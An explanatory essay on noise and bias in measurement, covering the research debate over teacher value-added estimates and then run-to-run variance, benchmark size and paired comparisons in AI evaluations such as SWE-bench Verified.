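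### Forecast bias and the evidence from New York

Experiments like these are expensive, and their intervals are wide. Chetty and colleagues wanted a more precise answer, and used school records from New York City covering 2.5 million children and about 18 million test scores. They defined the quantity they wanted to measure as forecast bias:

forecast bias = 1 − λ,

where λ is the average increase in students' scores when random assignment gives them a teacher rated one unit higher. If teachers rated 10 points higher raise scores by only 9 points, λ is 0.9 and the forecast bias is 10%.

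Chetty and colleagues had no random assignment, so they looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and a new teacher replaces one whose estimated value added is 0.3 lower. If the estimates are right, the average score for the whole grade should rise by 0.1. Because they used the average for the whole grade, it didn't matter which students got which teacher within the school. They estimated each teacher's value added without data from the two years they were comparing, so that the same luck wouldn't affect both the estimates and the change in scores.

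Their preferred estimate of forecast bias was 2.6%, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 9.1%. The method assumes that changes in staff don't coincide with changes in the students. As a separate check, they linked the school records to tax records and tested whether parents' income and other family characteristics missing from the value-added model could explain the teachers' apparent effects. In models that adjusted for earlier test scores, omitting these characteristics caused a forecast bias of at most 0.3%. Models that left out earlier scores had a forecast bias of more than 40%.

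*Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, by Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, used the same method and also found no forecast bias. The economist Jesse Rothstein disputes the validity of the teacher-switching test, but Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) point out in their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, that even by his lowest estimate from North Carolina, 86% of measured differences are due to the teachers. Their own figure in that reply is 95.7%, which implies a forecast bias of about 4%.

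The evidence is less favourable for outcomes other than test scores. In *Validating teacher effects on students' attitudes and behaviors*, Blazar also tested forecasts after random assignment and found that some remained substantially biased. A good result for maths scores therefore doesn't validate the same calculation for every outcome.

### What the forecasts are worth

Kane and Staiger found that a teacher's effect on test scores faded by about half each year, so value added might measure something too brief to matter. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) tested this in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* by following about a million of the New York students into adulthood. Students whose teacher in a single grade was one standard deviation higher in value added were 0.82 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, against an average of 37%, and earned 1.3% more at age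 28. They were also less likely to have children as teenagers.

The college result is better supported than the earnings result. When Chetty and colleagues used changes in staff instead of comparing students with similar records, they found almost the same effect on college attendance, 0.86 points. For earnings, the estimate from staff changes was too imprecise to be useful, so the earnings figure depends on the assumption that the researchers had adjusted for every relevant difference between the students.

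Chetty and colleagues then calculated how far noise in the estimates would reduce the benefit of acting on them. They considered a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek to replace the lowest 5% of teachers with average ones. If a district knew each teacher's current value added exactly, a replacement would raise the present value of students' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom. With estimates from three years of test scores, noise would reduce that gain by about a quarter, to $185,000.

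They also estimated that only 3.2% of the elementary maths teachers in the bottom 5% on three years of data would truly be better than the median. This is far below the error rates that Schochet and Chiang calculated, partly because it counts only very large mistakes and excludes teachers who are truly slightly below the median but far above the bottom 5%. The calculation also assumes that value added remains as informative once teachers' jobs depend on it.

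I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions. A district that wants to know whether a policy would help students on average can accept a fair number of mistakes about individual teachers, because the gains from correct decisions can outweigh them. A teacher facing dismissal has good reason to care about the chance of a mistake in their own case, even if the policy helps students on average.

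### Where shrinkage falls short

Shrinkage gives the best guess about a teacher, but that guess is still quite uncertain. In the earlier example, the teacher with a measured gain of 4 had an estimate of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 4.5, and the chance that the teacher is below average is about 23%. Kane and colleagues give a similar warning about their own data, in which many classes made large gains even though their teachers ranked in the bottom tenth.

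Forecasts can be right on average even when errors favour some teachers and hurt others, so low forecast bias doesn't show how accurate the individual ratings are. In their 2017 reply, Chetty and colleagues say that their method measures forecast bias but doesn't estimate the bias for individual teachers, which they think researchers should measure directly.

Shrinkage also makes it hard for good teachers with short records to stand out. Suppose a district pays a bonus to anyone whose shrunken estimate is at least 2. With the numbers used above, a teacher with ten years of data needs an average measured gain of 2.5, while a teacher with one year needs a gain of 6.5. If the newer teacher's true effect is 3, the shrunken estimate will average only 0.9. Raw rankings put the teachers or schools with the least data at both extremes, as North Carolina's small schools showed. Shrinkage tends to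 put them in the middle, which protects weak teachers with short records as much as it holds back strong ones.

Koedel and colleagues describe this bias towards the average as the drawback of shrinkage, and cite two studies that found it brought only limited improvements in accuracy. When all teachers have similar amounts of data, shrinkage changes every estimate by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In the Measures of Effective Teaching data for middle schools, the weight for one year of value added was 0.51 in maths but only 0.12 in English. A maths teacher's raw estimate of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.10, and an English teacher's raw estimate of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.04.

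The shrunken estimate also depends on which group's average it moves towards. If new teachers average one point below the others, a new teacher with a measured gain of 4 should get −1 + 0.31 × 5, or 0.55, rather than 1.24. This forecast is better if the group is relevant, but it gives two teachers with identical results different ratings because of how other people performed. Kane and colleagues made this kind of adjustment by including experience in their forecasts. They could test only comparisons within a school, because they couldn't randomly move students or teachers between schools.

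A lasting error is more serious, because the usual method of setting the weight treats anything that persists as real. If a teacher gets unusually motivated students every year, the district will shrink that teacher's results too little. In Los Angeles, the estimated spread of teachers' effects in maths was 0.448 without adjustment for the students, about twice the 0.219 Kane and Staiger found with their fullest adjustments.

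### Using shrunken estimates in a later regression

Researchers often want to know how teachers' value added relates to outcomes such as students' later earnings. If they use raw value-added estimates in a regression to predict those outcomes, noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. With a reliability of 0.5, the estimated slope will be half its true size. Many economists have assumed that shrinking the estimates first solves this problem.

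*Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (Chen, Gu and Kwon, 2026; first circulated in 2025) shows that shrinkage corrects measurement error in a regression only under a condition that researchers often overlook. Shrinkage works if every estimate is equally noisy. If the noise varies, the amount of shrinkage must also be unrelated to the outcome once we account for the teachers' true effects.

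Regressing later outcomes on shrunken estimates can give the wrong average slope. Suppose half the teachers have large classes and a shrinkage weight of 0.8, and the other half have small classes and a weight of 0.2. True effects have the same average and spread in both halves. The later outcome rises by one unit for each unit of true value added among teachers of large classes, but doesn't rise among teachers of small classes. The slope across all teachers should be 0.5. But shrinkage leaves much more variation in the estimates for teachers of large classes, so they count for more in the regression, and the estimated slope is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

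Chen and colleagues recommend an older correction, which uses the raw estimates and removes the noise from the variance:

slope = Cov(outcome, raw estimate) / (variance of raw estimates − average noise variance).

It gives the correct 0.5 in this example. They also prove that no more complex shrinkage method can improve on it without stronger assumptions. They compare the methods on two datasets, one on patent examiners and one on teachers in a low-income country, and find potentially important differences in one of them.

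Xie (2025), in *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions*, reaches the more favourable conclusion that regressing outcomes on shrunken estimates can give an unbiased slope and valid standard errors with no further correction. The two results are compatible because Xie mostly assumes that the noise is independent of the teachers' true effects and of the other influences on the outcome. Whether real data satisfy such assumptions is an empirical question, and it matters for the New York earnings results, which also come from a regression on shrunken estimates. However, Chen and colleagues' examples do not show that those results are wrong.

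Miller (2024) and Wang (2025) similarly treat noise in AI evaluation as something that evaluators can measure and reduce. They recommend repeating runs, comparing systems on the same questions, and reporting error bars. On this view, even a small gain can be informative if its error bars are narrow enough.

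## The case that a precise gain can still be biased

Averaging and shrinkage both deal with luck, which changes from year to year. Some errors repeat instead. We can write a teacher's measured gain as

measured gain = true effect + bias + noise.

Averaging more years of results reduces noise but not a constant bias. Suppose a teacher is exactly average, but her students each year would gain two points more than expected whoever taught them. If one year's result has a standard error of 3, a typical 95% interval after one year runs from −3.9 to 7.9, which includes the teacher's true effect, zero. After 25 years the standard error is 0.6 and the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2, so the district would wrongly be confident that the teacher is better than average.

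Sorting bias is the error that arises when schools assign students to teachers in a way related to how the students would have scored anyway. Rothstein (2009) explains in *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* that schools have many reasons to do this. Principals may group students of similar ability, or send weak readers to a teacher who is good at teaching reading. They may give easy classes to teachers they want to reward and troublemakers to teachers they want to leave. Parents also press for particular teachers. Value-added models adjust for earlier scores to remove these differences between students, so the dispute is over whether that adjustment is enough.

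### How last year's luck becomes a teacher effect

A principal who assigns students to classes based on last year's results is sorting them partly by luck. Suppose two students both have a true level of 50 that never changes, and both scored 50 in third grade. In fourth grade, one scores 56 through good luck and the other 44 through bad luck. The principal puts students who improved in one fifth-grade class and students who slipped in another. Both students should score about 50 at the end of fifth grade, so the first shows a gain of about −6 and the second a gain of about +6. Judged by plain gain scores, the second student's teacher would look about 12 points better, entirely because of regression to the mean.

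The effect is large in real data. Rothstein found that a North Carolina student whose reading gain was one standard deviation above average in fourth grade could be expected to have a gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average in fifth grade. Errors in the tests explain part of this, but the relationship stayed negative after correcting for them.

A model that predicts this year's score from last year's allows for some of this fall, but it predicts the same fall for every student with the same score. Earlier scores would improve the prediction. Among North Carolina students in the same school with equal fourth-grade reading scores and equal scores at the start of third grade, those who had scored one standard deviation higher at the end of third grade scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in fifth grade. A student who has just jumped to a high score is therefore more likely to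 drop back than one who was already there. If one teacher gets most of the students who jumped, their larger drop lowers the estimate of that teacher's effect.

### Testing teachers on a year before they taught the students

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what students learned in fourth grade. Rothstein used this fact in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2008, final version 2010) to build a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. If students' fourth-grade gains differ by fifth-grade teacher, the school probably didn't assign students to teachers at random.

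Rothstein began with the 99,071 students who were in fifth grade in North Carolina's public schools in 2000–01. The main test used the 55,142 with complete scores and a reliable link to a fifth-grade teacher, in about 3,040 classes at 868 schools. The first step was an ordinary value-added calculation, which compared students' fifth-grade gains between classes in the same school. Rothstein then kept the classes as they were and replaced the fifth-grade gains with the same students' fourth-grade gains. Small classes differ by chance, so in each case Rothstein subtracted the variance that sampling error would produce. The remaining spread, in standard deviations of student scores, was:

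| Model and outcome | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gains: fifth-grade gain | 0.149 | 0.113 |
| Plain gains: fourth-grade gain | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Adjusted for fourth-grade scores: fifth-grade gain | 0.150 | 0.109 |
| Adjusted for fourth-grade scores: fourth-grade gain | 0.067 | 0.076 |

The fourth-grade rows should be close to zero, but the false effects were about half as large as the apparent real ones in maths and about 70% as large in reading.

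One possible innocent explanation was that students who shared a good fourth-grade teacher had moved up together, making their next teacher seem responsible for their progress. To test this, Rothstein added the fourth-grade teachers to the models, using 40,661 students who had stayed at the same school. The false effects did not shrink. They were 0.090 in maths and 0.105 in reading for plain gains, and 0.079 and 0.091 in the adjusted model, although the adjusted maths result was no longer statistically significant. Schools had also mixed their students thoroughly between grades. Where there were three fifth-grade teachers, 35% of a student's classmates had been in the same class the year before, compared with about 33% under complete mixing.

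Sorting students by past gains biases a teacher's rating only if the unexplained part of a student's gain in one year is correlated with the unexplained part in the next. The correlation was −0.38 in maths and −0.37 in reading in the plain gain model, and −0.21 and −0.19 in the adjusted model. Because these correlations were negative, teachers whose students had done unusually well in fourth grade tended to get lower value-added estimates. In the plain gain model, this pattern was stronger than sampling error could explain.

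Some researchers compare each student's gain with the same student's average gain in other years, which removes any lasting difference in how fast students learn. This would solve the problem if principals assigned students to teachers based only on lasting differences. Fifth-grade teachers' false effects on third-grade gains would then be proportional to their false effects on fourth-grade gains, giving a correlation of 1 or −1. The actual correlations were −0.04 in maths and −0.06 in reading, so assignments evidently depended on something that changed from year to year.

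### How large the bias might be

The false effects show that sorting exists, but not how much it biases teachers' ratings. To estimate the bias, Rothstein compared the two simpler models with a fuller one that included all the earlier scores and teachers in the records. In maths, the teachers' estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.162 in both simpler models. The differences between these estimates and the fuller model's had a standard deviation of 0.060 for plain gains and 0.037 for the model that adjusted for last year's score. The adjustment therefore removed a good deal of this bias, and what remained was modest.

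That comparison covers only sorting on recorded information, but principals also know about students' behaviour, personalities and parents. Under a range of assumptions about how much they know, Rothstein estimated that the standard deviation of the bias in plain gains could plausibly be 50 to 75% of the standard deviation of teachers' estimated effects, and perhaps half that in the adjusted model. These larger figures are much less certain because they depend on how principals used unrecorded information. The 2009 article likewise found that some practical models are nearly free of bias if principals use only the records, but that even the best may be substantially biased if principals use more.

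Averaging over several years of data would reduce the bias from sorting if sorting favoured different teachers each year. Rothstein checked this by using students' earlier scores to predict the fifth-grade gains of each teacher's classes in 2000 and 2001. The predictions for the same teacher's two classes were positively correlated in both subjects, so part of the advantage from sorting repeats, and averaging would not remove it.

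### Why a model can fail the test and still be right

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, showed that a model can fail Rothstein's test even when it rates teachers correctly. For example, a school might receive its spring scores too late to use them and form fifth-grade classes from third-grade scores instead. Students' third-grade scores will then differ between fifth-grade teachers. But if third-grade achievement affects fifth-grade achievement only through fourth-grade achievement, a model that adjusts for fourth-grade achievement removes the difference. Keeping some of last year's classmates together can also make a model fail the test when its ratings are correct.

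They tested the argument on 16,000 simulated students and 800 simulated teachers whose true effects they knew. When schools sorted students on both of the two previous years' scores, the test statistic was 8.34, far above the 1.11 threshold for statistical significance. Yet after an adjustment for noise, the estimated effects correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. The false effects were more than twice as large as the estimated real effects, so their size is a poor guide to the amount of bias.

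A value-added model can fail the test even when schools assign teachers to classes at random. In one simulation, schools kept some classmates together from one year to the next, then assigned a teacher to each class at random. The model failed although its estimates were unbiased. It passed when the simulated schools assigned each student separately at random.

A model can also pass the test when it should fail. Goldhaber and Chaplin added a hidden influence on fifth-grade scores that was unrelated to earlier scores, and let schools sort students by it. The model passed, but its estimates correlated at only 0.60 with teachers' true effects. Rothstein has accepted that failing the test is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

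These results are a good reason not to treat the test as conclusive, but they answer only part of Rothstein's case. The harmless explanation requires that older scores add nothing once the model includes last year's score, and in North Carolina they did add something. Goldhaber and Chaplin also accept that sorting would probably cause bias if students' unexplained gains were correlated between years, as Rothstein found, but they think the bias would be small. In a simulation where that correlation was −0.25, close to North Carolina's, the estimated effects still had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. However, the simulation assumed that schools sorted students only on last year's score and chance, which is more favourable to the model than sorting by a principal who knows the students.

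Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, objected that the tests perform poorly in small samples and proposed an alternative that depends less on sample size. Rothstein's test uses data on 55,000 students, but it estimates a separate effect for each of about 3,040 classes, which average 18 students. If the formula for sampling error gives too low a figure for groups this small, some ordinary noise will remain and show up as a false effect.

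### Whether several years of data remove the bias

Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, repeated the test in San Diego. Using one cohort of students, they got results similar to Rothstein's. The false effects of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains had a standard deviation of 0.15, which was 63% of the standard deviation for the students' actual fourth-grade teachers (0.24). The equivalent share in North Carolina was 51%.

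They then used several cohorts and added more information about students and schools. The false effects fell to zero in a model that compared students' progress with their own earlier progress and included only fifth-grade teachers who had taught in all three years. They fell less in simpler models, where teachers who had taught in all four available years still showed false effects of 0.08 to 0.09, compared with real effects of about 0.23.

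Koedel and Betts attribute the improvement to sorting that changes from year to year. They cite as evidence that the average past gains of a teacher's incoming classes correlated at only about a third between years. If the bias repeats to the same extent, averaging three years would reduce its typical size by about a quarter, and no number of years could reduce it by more than about 42%, so a fall to zero is surprising. When they left out any one of the three cohorts, the false effects returned to between 0.06 and 0.09. Even if none of the bias repeated, adding a third year should reduce its typical size by only about a fifth, so chance probably contributed to the zero.

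In Kane and Staiger's experiment, however, a similar comparison with students' own averages badly understated the differences between teachers. A district that chose its model only by this placebo test might therefore choose one that forecasts poorly. Koedel and Betts's data better support their more modest recommendation that districts not judge teachers on a single year.

### The dispute over teachers who change schools

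Kane and Staiger's experiment is one answer to concerns about sorting bias, but Rothstein argued that it was too small, and perhaps too unrepresentative, to rule out anything except extreme bias. The larger dispute is about whether changes in staff coincide with changes in the students. Chetty and colleagues' finding of low forecast bias in New York depends on the assumption that they do not.

Rothstein repeated the analysis with North Carolina data and got much the same main result. He then ran a placebo test. A teacher who arrives in fifth grade this year cannot have raised the students' fourth-grade scores. Yet when the estimated value added of a grade's teachers rose, the students' scores from the year before tended to rise too. Rothstein concluded that changes in staff coincide with changes in the students, and that the New York method counts some of the difference as the teachers' effect.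 When he adjusted for the students' earlier scores, his estimate of the bias grew.

Chetty and colleagues replied that the placebo result is an artefact, because some of the same chance events affect both the value-added estimates and the students' earlier scores. Suppose the test compares fifth-graders in 2000 with fifth-graders in 2001, and estimates each teacher's value added from other years, including 1999. If something raised scores throughout the school in 1999, it inflated the estimates for that year's fifth-grade teachers. It also raised the scores of that year's fourth-graders, who became the fifth-graders of 2000. Now suppose one of those teachers leaves after 2000 and an equally good one arrives from another school. The grade's estimated value added falls, because the departing teacher's estimate was too high. The incoming students' earlier scores also fall, because the 2001 group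 took its fourth-grade test in an ordinary year. The placebo test would show a relationship although neither the teaching nor the students had changed, and adjusting for earlier scores could then introduce an error instead of removing one.

The two sides also disagree about teachers who have no value-added estimate because they lack data from other years. Chetty and colleagues left them out, and Rothstein argued that this made the bias look smaller. But in schools where every teacher had an estimate, the method showed no forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger reproduced both sides' findings in Los Angeles and sided with Chetty and colleagues.

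The researchers therefore agree on most of the numbers but not on how to interpret the relationship with earlier scores. Shared luck, as in the example, and real changes in the students can both produce it, and the correct adjustment depends on how much each contributes. The dispute covers a fairly narrow range of forecast bias, from about 4% to 14%. Even at 14%, value added would still be informative about teachers on average.

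Neither figure shows how wrong individual teachers' ratings may be. Suppose true effects have a variance of 4, the bias has a variance of 1, and weaker teachers tend to get the students who make them look better, so the covariance between true effects and bias is −1. Without noise, the estimates have a variance of 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, and their covariance with the true effects is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope of true effects on estimates is 3/3, or one, so there is no forecast bias. But the typical teacher's rating is wrong by one point, half the standard deviation of the true effects.

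### Teachers' apparent effects on height

Part of the difficulty is that teachers do affect test scores, so researchers have to separate a real effect from a false one. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using students' height as the outcome, which teachers cannot plausibly affect. It uses records of more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders in New York City between 2007 and 2010. School staff, usually the physical education teacher, measured them every year.

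In a common value-added model, fourth-grade teachers' "effects" on height had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English. By this estimate, a teacher one standard deviation above average would add about 0.65 inches to students' height in a year. Comparing teachers only within the same school reduced the standard deviation for height to 0.17. The pattern was similar in a national sample of younger children measured by trained assessors.

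Bitler and colleagues found little support for sorting as the explanation for teachers' apparent effects on height, though critics of value added can easily cite those effects as evidence of it. They detected sorting by earlier maths scores in more than 60% of schools, but by earlier height in only 10 to 11%, where chance alone would give about 5%. A teacher's apparent effects on height in successive years had a correlation of about zero or slightly below, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths. If the same teachers kept getting fast-growing students, the effects on height should have persisted. Bitler and colleagues could not, however, rule out sorting on characteristics missing from the records.

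They attribute the effects mainly to noise that a whole class shares in one year. When they randomly shuffled students among teachers 499 times, the fourth-grade effects on height had an average standard deviation of only about 0.06, so the chance mix of students could not explain most of the original 0.22. Shared measurement error, such as from measuring a whole class with a badly adjusted scale, could explain more of it. Models that separated a teacher's lasting effect from one-year classroom variation mostly estimated the effect on height as zero. The model that allowed teachers' effects to drift over time estimated 0.06 in fourth grade and 0.03 in fifth, no more than chance would produce.

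The height results therefore support the sceptics' argument about single years more than Rothstein's argument about sorting. They also support the defenders' methods, since several years of results were enough to expose the false effects. But few school systems use models that draw on several years of data, partly because they want a rating for the current year, and one year of data cannot separate a teacher's work from something else that happened to the class.

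A similar view in AI evaluation is that wrong baselines and missing controls matter more than the number of runs. If a new agent has better instructions or more computing time than the old one, running each a hundred times will give a precise estimate of the gain, but the estimate will still include the effect of that unfair advantage.

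## How much of a single-run difference between AI systems is noise

The most direct way to measure the noise in AI scores is to run the same system several times and see how much its scores differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems reported on GitHub. Automated tests check whether an agent has fixed each problem.

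### Ten runs of an unchanged agent

The experiment tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). Each combination ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Five of the configurations scored as follows:

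| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 1.1 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 60.6% | 66.6% | 1.6 |

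The distance between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is better for judging a single comparison. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. An unchanged agent's second score would differ from its first by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about a sixth of the time.

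A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so some of the variation between 0.7 and 1.8 is probably also due to chance.

Much of the noise comes from tasks that an agent can solve but often doesn't. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. In five runs, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. It therefore solved 37% of the tasks in some runs but not others, and its result on those tasks in any single run was partly luck. For Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold, that share was 27%.

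### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same text. But when Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0, the standard deviation across runs rose in four of their six comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. With only ten runs each, chance could explain any one of those increases. Temperature 0 may not have added noise, but it clearly did not make the results repeatable.

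One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The computers that run a language model process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

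That one token then becomes part of the text from which the model continues. In one SWE-bench task, an agent had to change a class called Paginator in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in one file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

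Such splits come early. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, most of the attempt came after the split.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, compares a coding model working alone with the same model helped by a simulated user. The user gives feedback only after a first attempt fails, so first-attempt results should differ between the two runs only by chance. All runs used temperature 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) had a different first-attempt result. If those changes were equally likely to go either way, they would typically shift the overall score by only about 1.1 points. For a single project with about 20 tasks, the typical shift would be nearly eight points, and one project went from 30% to 0%.

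### Why some benchmarks vary far more than others

Benchmarks with few tasks tend to give more variable scores, just as small schools do. The Jais Team ran each of its six Arabic-language models three times on a wide range of benchmarks (*Jais 3*, 2026). Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below one point. The average standard deviation was 0.2 points or less on ArabicMMLU, a knowledge test with more than 14,000 questions, and 3.1 points on a 100-question test of understanding long documents. ArabicMMLU has about 140 times as many questions, which alone should make its standard deviation about 12 times smaller, so test size accounts for nearly all of the difference.

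LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use external tools, has only 95 tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on it 23 times. The agent passed 55 tasks (57.9%) in its worst run and 73 (76.8%) in its best. Its average score was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The small number of tasks probably doesn't explain all of this variation. If chance affected each task separately, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. It would be that high only if the agent had the same 69% chance of solving every task, but real benchmarks contain tasks that an agent nearly always or never solves. With 23 runs, the observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is not reliably above 4.7, but it is well above what a realistic mix of tasks would give. Something may have affected many tasks in the same run,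 like the barking dog in Kane and Staiger's example.

LiveMCPBench also uses a language model as its judge. For every run, the judge writes new criteria for each task and then decides whether the agent met them, so an identical attempt could pass once and fail the next time. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't score the same attempts repeatedly, so their figure combines the agent's noise with the judge's. The judges in *Jais 3* always chose the most probable token, which should have made them steadier.

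Other evaluators have tried to separate noise in scoring from variation in what the agents produce. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents make computer programs run faster, and the score depends partly on timing. Scoring the same finished programs again changed a system's result by about 1.5 points, while independent runs by the agents had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Scoring accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, but this share is very uncertain because there were only three runs.

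Judging mattered less in *AgentLens* (2026), which tested one coding agent five times on 32 cases. The agent's score on a 100-point quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94, and 60% of the variance came from whether the agent reached a solution that passed formal checks. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The index probably stayed steady despite these mixed results because it gives partial credit, whereas a simple pass rate would have moved more.

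Two single runs of an unchanged system would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation only 5% of the time. The table gives this threshold for each of these standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard deviation of one run | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | over 14,000 | up to 0.2 | up to 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.9 to 5.0 |
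| AgentLens (quality index) | 32 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Arabic long-document test | 100 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Accelerate Bench | 32 | 2.5 to 4.4 | 6.9 to 12.2 |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 5.4 | 15.0 |

A three-point gain would thus be strong evidence on ArabicMMLU and almost none on LiveMCPBench.

Longer tasks give two runs more chances to diverge, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect noise to grow as agents take on longer work, although they didn't test this directly. The kind of task may matter as much as its length. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes repeated runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning systems for scientific problems. On one benchmark, most of the gain came from switching to a stronger underlying model, and this gain appeared in every run. On another, the agent had to find a less obvious way to reformulate the training objective, and did so in only two of four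 runs. A standard deviation describes such a case poorly, because a single run shows either the full benefit of the idea or none of it.

Some methods of using a model add noise of their own. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods, called reasoning strategies, such as having the model explore several lines of thought and keep the most promising. Each configuration was run 30 times. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs, so an evaluator who ran each once would pick the wrong one nearly a quarter of the time. If both sets of scores are roughly normal with the same spread, the gap between the two strategies' true averages is about one standard deviation of a single run.

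Several of these strategies ask a model to rate its own intermediate steps. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, Potatmitis and colleagues replaced those ratings with correct ones. Average scores rose and varied less between runs, so errors in the ratings had been a source of noise. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction also raised average scores, but the variation between runs stayed about the same.

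### Noise from the answers and noise from the questions

All of these spreads come from running a system repeatedly on the same tasks, so they leave out the variation that comes from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses "prediction noise" for the variation in a model's answers to a given question and "data noise" for the variation that comes from which questions were sampled.

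For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the two add up in a simple way. Let pᵢ be the system's chance of answering question i correctly, and p the average of these chances. A single result on question i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Then

prediction variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p − average of pᵢ²

data variance = average of (pᵢ − p)² = average of pᵢ² − p²

total variance = p − p² = p(1 − p).

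The total is the p(1 − p) in the usual formula for the standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/n). That formula therefore already includes the variation between runs, so an evaluator who adds a separate allowance for it counts it twice.

Running every question K times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise:

standard error² = (data variance + prediction variance/K) / n.

The data noise matters to an evaluator who wants to know how well a system fixes software in general. An evaluator who cares only about the 500 tasks in a benchmark can ignore it and get an almost exact answer from enough runs.

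The uncertainty in a model's score can depend greatly on whether the score is meant to describe only the problems tested or all problems of that kind. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6%. The 95% interval for its success rate was 4.1 points wide for those 99 problems, but 18.2 points wide for problems of that kind. Treating all 495 results as independent gives a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the tested problems and too narrow for problems of that kind. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for the choice of problems, they could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

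### Comparing two systems on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, some of the data noise cancels from the gain. For systems A and B, the two parts of the variance are

data variance of the gain = variance across questions of (pᵢ for B − pᵢ for A)

prediction variance of the gain = prediction variance of A + prediction variance of B.

A question that is equally hard for both systems adds nothing to the data variance of the gain. The two systems' prediction variances still add, because the random variation in each system's answers is independent of the other's.

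Wang shows how much this can matter with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Suppose two models each solve about half of them. The gap they need for statistical significance at the 5% level depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the scores as unrelated, one run each | 6 points | 12 points |
| Treat the scores as unrelated, average many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
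| Compare question by question, one run each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Compare question by question, average many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang rounds these figures, and the first gap is about 11 points before rounding. Averaging or pairing alone reduces the required gap by about a third, because each leaves most of one kind of noise. Using both reduces it to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

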